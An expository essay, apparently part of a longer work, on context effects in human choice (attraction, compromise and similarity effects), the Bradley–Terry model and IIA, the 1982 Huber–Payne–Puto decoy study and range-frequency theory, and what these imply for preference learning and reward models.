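# Context effects in human choice, and whether learned preference models must represent them

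## How choices are turned into utilities, and what a context effect breaks

A context effect is a systematic change in people's choices caused by the other options in view, or by options they saw shortly before. Psychologists, economists and marketing researchers have studied such effects since the early 1970s, usually with three options at a time, and have reported them in honeybees, frogs and monkeys as well as in people. They matter to anyone who infers people's preferences from their choices, including those who build recommender systems or train AI systems on human feedback. Most of these systems use a model of choice in which context effects cannot happen.

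*The elusiveness of context effects in decision making*, by Spektor, Bhatia and Gluth, uses road bikes as an everyday example. Bike A is lighter and more expensive than bike B, and the two are otherwise the same. Suppose buyers split evenly between them, and the shop then adds a third bike that is heavier and more expensive than B. In many experiments of this kind, more people then choose B, even though hardly anyone should buy the third bike and it is hard to see why adding it should change the split between A and B.

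### Where the third option sits

We can score each bike from 0 to 10 on cheapness and on lightness, so a higher number is always better. Each bike is then a point in a plane, and how a third bike may affect the choice between A and B depends on where it lies. The scores here are only for illustration.

| Bike | Cheapness | Lightness | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, the competitor | 3 | 7 | light and expensive |
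| B, the target | 6 | 4 | heavier and cheaper |
| D, for the attraction effect | 5 | 3 | worse than B on both scores, but cheaper than A |
| C, for the compromise effect | 9 | 1 | so cheap and heavy that B becomes the middle bike |
| S, for the similarity effect | 2 | 8 | close to A, a little lighter and a little dearer |

Each of the three added bikes is a decoy meant to help B. Bike D makes B look good because B beats it outright while A does not. An experiment published in 1982 first demonstrated this attraction effect. Bike C makes B the moderate choice. Itamar Simonson showed this compromise effect with cameras in 1989. *Extending the Bounds of Rationality* (Rieskamp, Busemeyer and Mellers, 2006) reviews his study, in which participants were roughly indifferent within each pair of cameras but chose the middle one more often than either extreme when all three were on offer. Bike S appeals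 to the same buyers as A, so it takes sales mostly from A and leaves B relatively stronger. Amos Tversky described this similarity effect in 1972.

The positions overlap, so the effects can conflict. Bike D is worse than B but also close to it, so under the similarity effect D would take buyers from B. Bike S puts A in the middle, so under the compromise effect A would gain buyers. In *An Illustrated Guide to Context Effects*, Davis-Stober, Marley and colleagues work through such conflicts and conclude that researchers need to say whether they predict that an effect will occur in a given choice set or only that it can.

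### Latent utility and the Bradley–Terry model

People do not always make the same choice when they face the same options again. Rieskamp and colleagues report that when participants see the same pair of gambles twice, and the two gambles have about equal expected value, they change their choice on roughly a quarter of the pairs. Models of choice therefore predict probabilities. They usually start by giving each option a latent utility, an unobserved number representing how much the person values it. On each occasion, the model adds a random error to each utility, and the person takes the option with the highest total.

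If the errors are independent and follow a particular bell-like curve (the Gumbel or extreme value distribution), the probability of choosing option a from choice set T is

P(a | T) = exp(u(a)) / Σ exp(u(b)), with the sum running over every option b in T.

This is the Bradley–Terry model. Strictly the name belongs to the case of two options, and economists call the general version the multinomial logit. Some authors multiply the utilities by a constant for how closely choices follow them; here that constant is part of the scale of u. With two options the formula turns around neatly:

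u(a) − u(b) = ln(P(a) / P(b)).

A utility gap of 0 between two options means a 50:50 split, and a gap of 1 means about 73:27. Only gaps matter, because adding the same amount to every utility does not change the probabilities.

### What the model rules out

Divide P(a | T) by P(b | T) and the sum cancels. What remains is exp(u(a) − u(b)), which contains nothing about the rest of the choice set. This property is the independence of irrelevant alternatives, or IIA: the ratio of two options' choice probabilities does not depend on what else is on offer. The converse also holds. Duncan Luce proved, in a theorem that Cerreia-Vioglio, Lindberg and colleagues (2020), in *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality*, restate, that if every option has some positive probability and the ratios are constant, then utilities exist that reproduce all the choices through the formula above. To test IIA is therefore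 to test the Bradley–Terry model. (The literature also uses the name IIA for other conditions, including a weaker one about the order of preferences rather than their ratio.)

Regularity is a more modest requirement: adding an option never raises the probability of choosing one already there. With positive probabilities, IIA implies it in one step. Let T be part of a larger choice set T′. Under IIA, the chance of picking a from T′ is the chance of picking anything from T, times the chance of picking a when only T is on offer:

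P(a | T′) = P(T | T′) × P(a | T).

The first factor is at most 1, so a's probability cannot go up.

Regularity does not imply IIA, as an example from the economist Gerard Debreu shows. A music lover slightly prefers a recording of Beethoven's Eighth Symphony to one of the Debussy quartet, choosing the Beethoven, say, 55% of the time. The shop then adds a second recording of the same symphony under a different conductor. The Beethoven choices might now split into 28% and 27%, while Debussy stays at 45%. Neither original option is chosen more often than before, so regularity holds, but IIA fails because the ratio of the original Beethoven recording to Debussy has dropped from 55:45 to 28:45. A Bradley–Terry model that gave the two Beethoven recordings equal utility would have predicted a drop to 29% for Debussy.

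All three context effects break IIA. Whether they also break regularity depends on whether an option gains only relative to its rival or gains in absolute terms:

- The attraction effect breaks regularity by definition, because the target's own share rises. De Peuter, Zhu and colleagues, in *Preference Learning of Latent Decision Utilities with a Human-like Model*, give a hypothetical case in which 30% of people prefer a trip to London over one to Paris, both with free coffee. Add the London trip without the coffee, and 40% now choose London with it.
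- The compromise effect comes in two versions. In Simonson's, the middle option's share rises and regularity fails. In a weaker version the middle option gains only relative to one of the extremes, and regularity can survive.
- The similarity effect, as Tversky defined it, concerns relative shares. It is compatible with regularity, although a stronger form in which the dissimilar option's own share rises is not.

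IIA can fail in pooled data even when no individual is subject to a context effect. Rieskamp and colleagues describe a market in which half the buyers care mostly about price and half mostly about comfort. A second cheap car takes sales from the first cheap car and none from the luxury one, so the market as a whole violates IIA even though every buyer has stable preferences. A mixture of stable preferences cannot violate regularity, however. If each person chooses the available option they rank highest at that moment, and the mix of rankings does not depend on what is on offer, then adding an option cannot increase the share of an existing one. The attraction effect, which violates regularity, is therefore stronger evidence of context dependence than a similarity effect.

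Davis-Stober and colleagues report two facts that limit how far this argument extends. First, in one experiment that tested participants on every subset of a set of options, the researchers found strong evidence against stable random rankings for only four of 141 people. Second, many experiments never offer A and B alone. They compare choices from A, B and a decoy for A with choices from A, B and a decoy for B. A shift between A and B across these sets refutes IIA but not regularity. Neither set contains the other, so regularity places no direct limit on the comparison, and a suitable mixture of rankings can reproduce the shift.

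### From choices to a utility function

Preference learning uses a choice model in reverse, to infer utilities from choices. Given a record of the options people saw and how they chose, ranked or rated them, the learner looks for the utility function that makes those responses most probable. The system can then use this function to score options nobody has compared yet, and so to predict choices, make recommendations or train another system. Recommender systems are perhaps the best-known use, according to *Advances in Machine Learning for the Behavioral Sciences* (2019). The method has also taught robots to hand objects to people, and it produces the reward model used in training language models. Lambert's *On "Preferences" and Preference Data* calls the Bradley–Terry formula the backbone of this reward modeling. The formula can be fitted from pairwise comparisons alone and its probabilities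 are simple to compute, as *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) points out, which helps explain its popularity.

### A decoy in the data

Suppose A and B really are equally good, so that buyers who see only those two split 50:50. The learner has no record of that choice. Its data come from 1,000 buyers who saw A, B and the decoy D. Nobody took D, 600 took B and 400 took A. The fit pushes D's utility far down and sets the other two to match the observed odds:

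u(B) − u(A) = ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.41.

The true gap is 0, and more data of the same kind will not correct the estimate. Increasing the sample from 1,000 buyers to 100,000 only shrinks the standard error, from about 0.06 to about 0.006.

For a recommender, the harm depends on the true gap between the bikes. If they are exactly tied, always putting B first harms nobody. If A is better by 0.2 and the decoy shifts the estimate toward B by the same 0.41, the learner puts B ahead by 0.21 and recommends the worse bike. If A is better by 1, the learner understates the lead but still ranks A first. A shift of 0.41 can reverse only those rankings in which the true gap is smaller than 0.41.

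Now suppose the decoys favour each bike equally often. Five hundred buyers see a decoy for B and split 300 to 200 for B, while another 500 see a decoy for A and split 300 to 200 for A. Each bike is chosen 500 times in total, so the estimated gap is ln(1) = 0 and the error disappears. The model is still wrong about every choice set it was fitted to, because it predicts an even split where buyers split 60:40 or 40:60. That matters to someone forecasting sales on a particular product page, but not to someone who only wants to know which bike is better.

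How well the decoys' effects cancel depends on how evenly the decoys are balanced. If three quarters of them favour B over an equal option, B's pooled share is 55% and the learner infers a gap of 0.20. When the options are unequal, even balanced decoys bias the estimate slightly. With a true gap of 1 and decoys that shift it by 0.41 in each direction, the learner estimates a gap of 0.96.

All of this assumes there is a true gap to recover. De Peuter and colleagues assume a stable utility function and attribute context effects to how people compare options, but they note that some researchers have taken the effects as a sign that people have no stable preferences. If those researchers are right, there is no true gap, so 0.41 is not a mistaken estimate of one.

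### Four responses

The simplest response is to ignore context effects and keep the Bradley–Terry model. The balanced decoys above are the best argument for this. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, however, call IIA a crucial shortcoming and cite earlier work in which many datasets violate it. But a dataset can violate IIA just because its users differ, so we can't tell from these violations how often decoys distort anyone's choices.

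A second approach is to learn the effects from data, without a theory of what causes them. *Learning Interpretable Feature Context Effects in Discrete Choice* (2020) presents methods for finding them in large existing choice datasets. But Cherapanamjeri and colleagues proved that, in their model, pairwise comparisons cannot identify correlations between the utilities of different options. If all the options have the same average utility, each option in a pair is chosen half the time, whatever the correlations are. Choices of the best of three options are enough to identify the correlations. However, their model is a mixture of stable rankings, so it can produce a similarity effect but never an attraction effect.

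A preference learner can also include a psychological model of how people choose. In the model that De Peuter and colleagues adapt, people have only a noisy sense of each option's utility and supplement it with noisy comparisons of the options' attributes. A decoy can then change people's choices without changing their utilities, and a learner that uses this model can account for the effect. But the psychological model may be wrong or incomplete. Spektor and colleagues review experiments in which swapping the rows and columns of the table describing the options reversed the compromise effect and nearly removed the attraction effect. They argue that the leading theories cannot explain why.

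Because choices are sensitive to layout, another option is to keep the model and change how people are asked. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, with people who compared short stretches of a simulated vehicle's driving. They showed participants the quantities that people are assumed to use under the learner's model, trained them to follow that model, or reworded the question. Displaying the quantities and training participants each brought choices close to the model. However, displaying the quantities requires knowing the reward function in advance, and outside the laboratory that function is what the learner is trying to find. In a follow-up, the training failed to carry over to a new task for one of the models. Rewording, the easiest of the three, had significant effects only for some models in some settings.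 None of these experiments involved a decoy, so they support the general idea of fitting the question to the model but don't show whether it works against context effects.

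## The 1982 experiment that found the attraction effect

By the late 1970s, choice researchers had found many exceptions to IIA but none to regularity, which Duncan Luce described in 1977 as the only general property of choice probabilities that no experiment had refuted. Huber, Payne and Puto, at Duke University's business school, set out to refute it in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives* (1982). The question also mattered to firms, which used choice models to forecast how a new product would change the market. Nearly all of these models implied that a new product could never raise an existing product's share.

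Theorists had already imagined exceptions to regularity. A woman in a small town might like a hat less if the shop had a second one just like it, because a neighbour could buy it. A diner who never orders the most expensive dish might order it once the menu lists a more expensive one. Both people follow a rule about the choice set. Huber and colleagues wanted to find a violation of regularity that didn't depend on such a rule and occurred with ordinary products.

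They looked for it among dominated options, which earlier experiments had mostly left out. One option dominates another if it is at least as good on every attribute and better on at least one. If nobody ever picks the dominated option (the decoy) over the one that dominates it (the target), the Bradley–Terry model requires an infinite utility gap between them. But some people pick the competitor over the target, and some pick the decoy over the competitor, so those two gaps are finite and cannot add up to an infinite one. For example, if target and competitor split 50:50 and 20% of people prefer the decoy to the competitor, the model predicts that 20% will also prefer the decoy to the target.

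Luce restricted his theory to choice sets without dominated options. Other theorists assumed that people discard a dominated option first and then choose as if it had never been there.

### Four places to put a decoy

The participants were 153 students in graduate and undergraduate business classes. They chose among beers, cars, restaurants, lotteries, film, and television sets, and each option had two attributes. For cars, these were ride quality and gas mileage. For beers, they were the price of a six-pack and an average quality rating out of 100 from a blind taste test, and the students said which beer they would buy based only on that information.

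Huber and colleagues used the beers to illustrate four ways of placing a decoy.

| Beer | Price | Quality | Effect of adding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | $1.80 | 50 | |
| Competitor | $2.60 | 70 | |
| Range decoy (R) | $1.80 | 40 | Quality now spans 30 points instead of 20 |
| Extreme range decoy (R*) | $1.80 | 30 | Quality now spans 40 points |
| Frequency decoy (F) | $2.20 | 50 | A third price falls between the other two |
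| Range-frequency decoy (RF) | $2.20 | 40 | Quality spans 30 points and a third price appears |

The target dominates all four decoys, and the competitor dominates none of them because it costs more. Decoys can be placed the same way for the competitor. For example, a beer at $3.00 with a quality of 70 is an R decoy for the $2.60 beer.

The researchers split the students at random into four groups, and each group saw one decoy in every category. In each category, two groups saw a decoy for one option and two saw a decoy for the other. No category used all four placements, and no group saw an R* decoy for beer.

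### The gains in target share

For comparison, 102 students chose between the same pairs without a decoy. The table shows how many percentage points the target gained over its share in that session. Where a cell holds two numbers, two groups saw that kind of decoy.

| Category | R | R* | RF | F | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beer | +20, +18 | | −8 | +10 | 10.0 |
| Cars | +22 | | +11 | +8, +11 | 13.0 |
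| Restaurants | +21 | | +13, +17 | −9 | 10.5 |
| Lotteries | +6, +16 | −7 | | −7 | 2.0 |
| Film | −4 | +16 | | −5, +8 | 3.8 |
| TV sets | +7 | +8, +37 | | +12 | 16.0 |
| Average | 13.3 | 13.5 | 8.3 | 3.5 | 9.2 |

The target's share rose in 18 of the 24 comparisons. With an R decoy, for example, the $1.80 beer's share rose from 43% to 63%. The two range placements raised the target's share by about 13 points each, RF by about 8 and F by about 4. Only the gain for F was not statistically significant.

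The 9-point average slightly overstates the failure of regularity, which concerns the target's share of all choices. The group sizes show that the average leaves out the 2% to 3% of choices that went to the decoy. In the first version of the paper, Huber, Payne and Puto (1981) also counted everyone who saw a decoy. They found an average gain of 7 points, with increases in 10 of 12 comparisons after pooling the placements.

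The baseline is also questionable because it came from a session two weeks later, and most of those students had already seen the decoys. But the case against regularity does not depend on it. Counting everyone, the cheaper beer got 49% when the decoy was meant to favor it, and the more expensive beer got 69% when the decoy was meant to favor that one. Under regularity, neither figure can exceed that beer's share in a choice between the two alone. Those two shares add up to 100%, so the figures should add up to no more than that, but they add up to 118%. Across the six categories the sum averages 114%, nearly five standard errors above 100% if we treat the choices as independent. A mixture of stable rankings can explain some shifts between opposing decoys, as Davis-Stober and colleagues point out, but it cannot push this sum above 100%.

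### The same students two weeks later

For 93 students, the researchers could compare each person's choices with and without the decoy. The effect was much smaller in this comparison, with the target getting 53% of choices without the decoy and 56% with it. In 69 cases a student chose the competitor without the decoy and the target with it, and in 40 cases the reverse. That difference is statistically significant, but only marginally so if choices of the decoy count against the target, as a test of regularity requires.

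Huber and colleagues attributed the smaller within-student effect to carry-over. Students who had picked the target when a decoy was present may simply have repeated that choice two weeks later, which would hide part of the effect. The second session had no decoys, and each option had been the target for about half the students, so without carry-over targets should have received about 50% of choices. They received almost 53%, which fits this explanation, but the excess is little more than one standard error and may be chance. If it is carry-over, the decoys' full effect on these students was about 6 points, close to the 7 points found between groups.

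### Why stretching the range further did not help

The range decoys were based on the psychologist Allen Parducci's theory that people judge a value partly by its place in the range they see. With only two beers on offer, the 20-point quality gap is the whole range. An R decoy widens the range so that the gap is two thirds of it, and an R* decoy widens it further so that the gap is half. The cheap beer's lower quality should therefore matter less with R* than with R, and R* should help the target more. On average the extra widening made no difference, and Huber and colleagues concluded that widening the range could not fully explain the effect.

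Their evidence on this point is weak, because they mostly tested the two placements in different categories. R did best with beer, cars and restaurants, where they never tried R*. In the three categories that had both, R raised the target's share by about 6 points and R* by 13.5. But R*'s advantage comes from a single group of about 38 students, in which one television's share rose from 25% to 62%. They tested only two targets with both kinds of decoy, and the results conflict. The television gained 7 points with R and 37 with R*, while a lottery gained 6 with R and lost 7 with R*.

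Huber and Puto tested the range idea again in 1983 and, according to Simonson and Tversky's *Choice in Context* (1992), found that extending the range had no significant effect on choice. This result supports the original conclusion better than the 1982 averages do.

### Other explanations

Huber and colleagues offered several other reasons why a decoy might help, and did not choose between them:

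- A third price may draw attention to price, or make the 80-cent difference between the beers seem larger. This was the reasoning behind the F decoy, which turned out to be the weakest.
- Two similar options may suggest that this kind of product is popular, which matters to someone who wants to choose what others would choose.
- People may compare options two at a time and drop the loser, so that the decoy sometimes eliminates the competitor before it meets the target.
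- People may compare every pair and count wins. The target has one certain win, against the decoy, and the competitor has none.
- People may look for an easy decision. Target against decoy is the easiest comparison, and some may stop there.

They also noticed that the placements nearest the competitor worked worst, so a decoy's closeness to the target may matter more than dominance itself.

Later work disagrees about the popularity idea. Mishra, Umesh and Stem (1993), in *Antecedents of the Attraction Effect*, found support for it with beer, cars and television sets. Simonson and Tversky objected that if people were drawn to the crowded part of the range, they should later choose options close to those they had seen earlier. In their experiments, people tended to choose the option farthest from the earlier ones.

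We can check the knockout idea against the 1982 figures. Suppose people pick the first pair at random and the target always beats the decoy. The decoy changes the choice only of someone who prefers the competitor to the target and the decoy to the competitor. If this person first compares the competitor with the decoy, the competitor drops out and the target wins. If they first compare the target with the competitor, the target drops out and the decoy wins. Both starts are equally likely, so the target should gain as many choices as the decoy receives. The target gained 7 points, while the decoy received 2 or 3. Random knockouts would therefore explain roughly a third of the effect, unless people tend to compare the decoy with the competitor first.

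Simonson (1989), in *Choice Based on Reasons*, proposed that a dominated option gives people a reason they can state for choosing the target. Someone torn between price and quality can at least point out that the target is better than the decoy. The attraction effect was stronger among students he told that classmates would evaluate their choices and might ask them to justify them. His experiment also had a cleaner baseline than the 1982 one because separate students chose from the pair without a decoy. In one question, 31% chose a $1.90 beer from the pair, 43% chose it when it dominated a third beer, and 19% chose it when its rival dominated the third beer. All four targets in his beer and car questions gained share compared with the pair, by 8 to 23 percentage points.

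These were choices on paper, but the effect has also appeared with real goods. Simonson and Tversky told students that some of them would receive $6, which they could trade for a pen. When the only pen available was an elegant Cross pen, 36% chose it over the money. When an unattractive second pen was also available, 46% chose the Cross pen and 2% chose the other pen. The increase is only marginally significant. *The Limits of Attraction* (2014) reports that the effect typically disappears when people experience a product directly.

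### The similarity effect

Most of the 1982 decoys were more similar to the target than to the competitor. Under the prevailing view, from *Elimination by aspects* (Tversky, 1972), this should have hurt the target. In Tversky's model, people think of options as bundles of desirable features, or aspects. A person picks an aspect at random, with more important aspects more likely to be picked, drops every option that lacks it, and repeats this until one option is left. Kohli and Jedidi (2015) point out that people in this model do not maximize utility, although the multinomial logit is a special case of the model.

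An example shows how the model produces a similarity effect. Suppose bikes A and B have no aspects in common, and each bike's aspects have a total weight of 10. Each bike then wins half the time. Now add bike S, which shares aspects of weight 9 with A, while A and S each have one unshared aspect of weight 1. The total weight is now 21. B wins whenever one of its aspects comes up first, so its share is 10/21, or 48%. A and S split the rest and get 26% each. The new bike has taken almost all its buyers from A. A Bradley–Terry model with equal utilities would have given every bike 33%.

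If S loses the one aspect it does not share, A dominates it. The total weight goes back to 20, B keeps its 50%, A gets the other 50% and S gets nothing. Tversky's model correctly predicts that nobody buys a dominated option, but it also predicts that adding one leaves the other options' shares unchanged, so it cannot reproduce the gains that Huber and colleagues found.

Huber and colleagues note that earlier experiments had found the similarity effect in both individuals' choices and pooled shares. A gasoline question from Simonson and Tversky shows the same pattern. When students could choose 87-octane fuel at $1.01 a gallon or 90-octane at $1.14, 42% chose the 90-octane. When another group could also choose 93-octane at $1.21, 48% chose the 87-octane, 23% the 90-octane and 29% the 93-octane. Among students who chose one of the first two fuels, the 90-octane's share fell from 42% to 32%,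 so the new fuel took more share from the option closer to it. However, the drop is only about one standard error, and similarity may not be the cause. Simonson and Tversky suggested that the third fuel made the 90-octane look like a bad deal, because the first three extra octane points cost 13 cents and the next three only 7.

### The compromise effect

The idea for the compromise effect came partly from the 1983 follow-up, in which the added option was inferior to the target but not strictly dominated by it. Students said afterwards that the target had felt like the safe or compromise choice. Simonson asked whether being in the middle was enough to make an option more attractive, even with no inferior option in the set.

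He gave 372 students choices in five product categories, including televisions that varied in price and picture quality. Students chose a $299 set 23% of the time when it was the cheapest of three, and 48% of the time when a cheaper set made it the middle option. Across the five categories, an option's share of choices averaged 17.5 percentage points higher when it was in the middle than when it was at an extreme, and nine of the eleven differences were statistically significant. The effect was not reliably stronger among students who expected to justify their choices, whereas the attraction effect was.

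An added extreme option usually takes some buyers from the middle one, so the similarity effect can mask the compromise effect. Simonson avoided this problem in an experiment on calculator batteries by describing a third battery but telling students it was unavailable. All the students therefore chose between the same two batteries, one that lasted 12 hours with a 2% chance of corrosion and one that lasted 14 hours with a 4% chance.

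| Unavailable battery | Chose 12 hours | Chose 14 hours |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57% | 43% |
| 10 hours, no corrosion | 66% | 34% |
| 16 hours, 6% corrosion | 40% | 60% |

Simonson and Tversky repeated the test with real Minolta cameras, using pictures and prices from a store catalogue. A group of 106 students split evenly between a $169.99 model and a $239.99 model. Another 115 could also choose a $469.99 model, and they split 22%, 57% and 21%, from cheapest to most expensive. The middle camera's share of the choices between the two cheaper models rose from 50% to 72%. It would have fallen if the expensive camera had taken buyers mainly from the middle one, the model most like it. This is clear evidence against IIA but not against regularity, because the middle camera's overall share rose by only 7 points, about one standard error.

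They attributed the effect to extremeness aversion. People compare options with one another and weigh an option's disadvantages more heavily than its advantages. A middle option has only small disadvantages compared with either neighbour, while each extreme has a large one compared with the other extreme.

Adding a middle option can hurt one extreme more than the other. When students chose between a $39.99 Emerson cassette player and a $149.99 Sony, 51% chose the Emerson and 49% the Sony. When another group could also choose a $64.99 Sony, 48% chose it, 43% chose the expensive Sony and 9% chose the Emerson. Simonson and Tversky found the same asymmetry with dental insurance and binoculars, and suggested that buyers see quality as the purpose of a purchase and price as only the means. A choice model that only gave the middle option a bonus would not predict this asymmetry, because it would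 leave the two extremes about equally popular.

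## Range-frequency theory tested on decoys

Parducci's range-frequency theory, which inspired the 1982 decoys, is about ratings rather than choices. He based it on experiments in which people judged one thing at a time, such as the heaviness of a weight or the sweetness of a lemonade. We can use the theory to calculate a score for each of the 1982 beers and check how much of the attraction effect it explains.

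### Range and rank in ratings

When people lift a series of weights and rate each one from "very light" to "very heavy", their rating of any one weight depends on the others in the series. Parducci, in *Contextual Skewing and Overall Mean Judgment*, describes the rating as a compromise between two quantities:

J = w × R + (1 − w) × F.

J is the judged value on a scale from 0 to 1. R is the item's position in the range, from 0 for the lowest item to 1 for the highest. F is its rank, given as the share of the other items below it. The constant w, between 0 and 1, sets how much range counts compared with rank.

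Suppose people see squares with sides of 1, 5, 7, 8 and 9 cm. The 5 cm square is halfway up the range, so R is 0.5, but only one of the other four squares is smaller, so F is 0.25. With w = 0.5, its judged size is 0.375. If the sides are instead 1, 2, 3, 5 and 9 cm, R is still 0.5 but F is 0.75, so the judged size of the 5 cm square rises to 0.625, an increase of a quarter of the scale.

Real shifts can be this large. In a 1971 experiment by Parducci and Perrett, people rated a mid-sized square about a quarter of the scale lower when most of the squares were large than when most were small. Parducci lists ten such comparisons, with squares, numbers, sweet drinks, sums of money and photographs of faces. In all ten, people rated the item near the middle lower when high values were common.

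The average rating of a whole series moves the other way. In a 1968 experiment, participants turned over cards to win small sums and rated how satisfying each one was. One group won between 1 and 21 cents a card, mostly near the top of that range. Another won between 7 and 27 cents, mostly near the bottom. Both groups averaged 14 cents a card, but on a seven-point scale the first group's average satisfaction was 4.5 and the second's was 3.4. With w = 0.5, the formula predicts 4.5 and 3.5. It also predicts that raising half of the first group's 21-cent prizes to 30 cents would lower their average satisfaction to 4.0, because every other prize would look worse beside the new maximum.

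Parducci distinguished pleasure from utility and did not conclude that people would choose the more satisfying series. Someone offered both might well prefer the one with the 27-cent prizes. The formula describes ratings, which would include the scores people give to AI outputs. Using it to predict choices requires a further assumption, which Huber and colleagues made by analogy when they designed their decoys.

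### The 1982 beers, worked through

To apply the formula, we can assume buyers judge each beer's cheapness and quality separately, with w = 0.5, and add the two judgements. Beers tied on an attribute each get the average of their ranks. With only the target ($1.80, quality 50) and the competitor ($2.60, quality 70) on offer, each beer is best on one attribute and worst on the other, so both score 1.

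Now add the R decoy, at $1.80 with a quality of 40:

- On cheapness, the target is at the top of the range, so R = 1. It ties with the decoy for the top two ranks. It beats the competitor and gets half credit for the tie, so F = 0.75. Its judged cheapness is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.875.
- On quality, the target is 10 points up a 30-point range, so R = 0.33. It beats one of the other two beers, so F = 0.5. Its judged quality is 0.5 × 0.33 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.417.
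- The competitor is still the dearest beer and the best, so it scores 0 + 1 = 1.

The target's total is 1.292, an advantage of 0.29. The same steps give the other rows of the table. The last column repeats the average gains in the target's share across all six product categories.

| Decoy | Target's cheapness | Target's quality | Target's total | Predicted advantage | Observed gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
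| R ($1.80, 40) | 0.875 | 0.417 | 1.292 | 0.29 | 13.3 |
| R* ($1.80, 30) | 0.875 | 0.500 | 1.375 | 0.38 | 13.5 |
| F ($2.20, 50) | 1.000 | 0.125 | 1.125 | 0.13 | 3.5 |
| RF ($2.20, 40) | 1.000 | 0.417 | 1.417 | 0.42 | 8.3 |

The theory predicts the right direction for all four decoys and correctly ranks F last. But it ranks RF first, whereas RF came third and, with beer, lowered the target's share.

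A different w would not fix this. The formula puts R* ahead of R by w/6 and RF ahead of R by (1 − w)/4. The observed gains for R and R* were equal, which requires w = 0, but for RF to do no better than R, w must be 1.

The treatment of ties matters more. If buyers rank the distinct values and ignore duplicates, the advantages become 0.42 for R, 0.50 for R*, 0 for F and 0.42 for RF, which is closer to the observed order. The data are also too noisy to determine the order among the stronger decoys. Huber and colleagues found that R and R* each had a larger effect than F, but no other difference between placements was statistically significant.

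They suggested that RF did poorly because its inferiority is harder to see. A buyer can quickly dismiss the R decoy, which costs the same as the target and is worse, whereas the RF decoy differs from the target in both price and quality. Range-frequency theory cannot account for this explanation, because its formula ignores whether one beer dominates another. Both beers would dominate a fifth decoy priced at $2.60 with a quality of 40, but the formula gives the target an advantage of 0.29, the same as for R. If people respond to dominance, this decoy should not favour either beer.

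### Weights, values or credit for dominating

The psychologist Douglas Wedell ran a test of this kind in 1991. He distinguished three ways in which a decoy might help the target:

- It may change the weights, so that buyers care less about quality or more about price.
- It may change the values. Buyers care about quality as much as before, but a 50 looks better next to a 40. Range-frequency theory is an explanation of this type.
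- It may give the target credit for dominating something, for example because the choice becomes easier to justify.

In one experiment, Wedell used gambles such as a 50% chance of $20 and a 30% chance of $33. *The attraction effect and its explanations* (Castillo, 2017) describes the crucial decoy, a 30% chance of $18. This decoy extends the range of prizes downward, which should help the $20 gamble, but both original gambles dominate it. The decoy had no effect, so Wedell concluded that changed weights do not explain the attraction effect.

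The null result is just as hard to explain with range-frequency theory. With w = 0.5, the formula gives the $20 gamble an advantage of 0.19 both with this decoy and with a decoy of $18 at 50%, which only the $20 gamble dominates. A model that gives an option credit for dominating another explains the null result directly.

Castillo objects that the decoy widened the range of prizes only from $13 to $15, perhaps too little for anyone to notice. This is a fair defence of theories that rely on range alone, but a weaker one of Parducci's, because about two thirds of the 0.19 comes from rank, which changes even when the range widens only slightly.

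It is hard to tell from choices alone whether a decoy changes the weight buyers give to an attribute or how they value its levels. Suppose an R decoy makes the competitor's 20-point lead in quality count for two thirds as much as before. Buyers may care less about quality, or 20 points may look smaller to them, and either change would produce the same choices between the two beers. Wedell and Pettibone (1996), in *Using Judgments to Understand Decoy Effects in Choice*, therefore asked for judgements as well. According to Xu (2008), in *An examination of the effect of asymmetrically dominated decoys on consumer choice*, they found no support for changed weights and some support for each of the other two explanations.

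Bonaccio and Reeve disputed that conclusion in 2006, arguing that Wedell and Pettibone had tested a misreading of the 1982 paper. Wedell and Pettibone took the changed-weights explanation to mean that buyers give more weight to the attribute on which the target is better, whereas Bonaccio and Reeve took it to mean that buyers give more weight to the attribute whose values vary more. The predictions for an R decoy are therefore opposite. An R decoy spreads out the quality scores, so on Bonaccio and Reeve's reading buyers should care more about quality, which by itself would help the competitor.

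Xu tested both readings by mailing a survey to 960 people on the electoral roll of a New Zealand city. The attraction effect was strong. The results strongly supported changed values, gave some support to credit for dominating, and gave little to either version of changed weights. Xu also included a group that saw no decoy, and concluded from it that Wedell and Pettibone's comparison of opposing decoys was a weak test of the effect.

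However, ratings are a doubtful way to measure whether people's values have changed. People in Parducci's experiments spread their ratings over the whole scale, so a quality of 50 may get a higher rating beside a 40 even if no one would pay more for it. Wedell's test with a symmetrically dominated gamble avoids this problem because it relies only on choices.

### Decision by sampling

Parducci's formula describes how ratings depend on rank but not how a person would arrive at a rank. Stewart, Chater and Brown proposed a process for this, decision by sampling, in 2006. In this theory people have no stored scale of value. To judge a price of $1.80, a person samples a few other prices, some from the shelf and some from memory. They only have to compare each one with $1.80 and count how often $1.80 is better. The proportion of comparisons that $1.80 wins is its subjective value. Over many samples,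 this proportion approaches the price's rank among all the prices the person might have sampled.

The theory could also explain why an extra $10 seems to matter less as sums grow. Most of the sums people remember are small, so going from $10 to $20 passes many of them, while going from $1,010 to $1,020 passes hardly any. On this view, the curve of diminishing utility reflects the distribution of sums a person has experienced, and it would have a different shape if their recent experience had a different distribution.

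If buyers sample only the beers in front of them, and a tie counts as half a win, decision by sampling is equivalent to the formula with w = 0. The target's predicted advantage is then 0.25 for R, R* and F, and 0.50 for RF. This explains why stretching the range further did not help, which a range theory can't explain. But it also implies that F should work as well as R, and R's gain was almost four times as large. The prediction for RF becomes even less accurate.

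Evidence that people value gambles relative to other gambles is stronger. Stewart, Chater and colleagues asked people for the certainty equivalent of a gamble, the sure sum they would find as good as the gamble itself. The sums people could choose from strongly influenced their answers, and the gambles on offer influenced which one they picked. Range-frequency theory can also account for these results, so they do not establish sampling as the explanation.

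Later experiments tested whether the utility curve itself changes. In 2015 Stewart, Reimers and Harris gave different groups choices between gambles whose prizes came from different distributions. When they fitted a utility curve to each group's choices, the curves differed in the way decision by sampling predicts. In 2019 a larger team, led by Alempaki and including Stewart, repeated the work and found the same differences, but also found them in experiments designed so that decision by sampling predicted none. When the team compared choices without fitting a curve, the differences disappeared. Their simulations showed that an imperfect choice model, fitted to different sets of questions, can produce different curves for people whose preferences are identical.

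That finding applies to preference learning in general. A learner whose model is slightly wrong may infer different utilities from two sets of questions even when context does not affect anyone's choices. A change in fitted utilities is therefore weaker evidence of a context effect than a change in choices on the same question.

### The sign of the range effect

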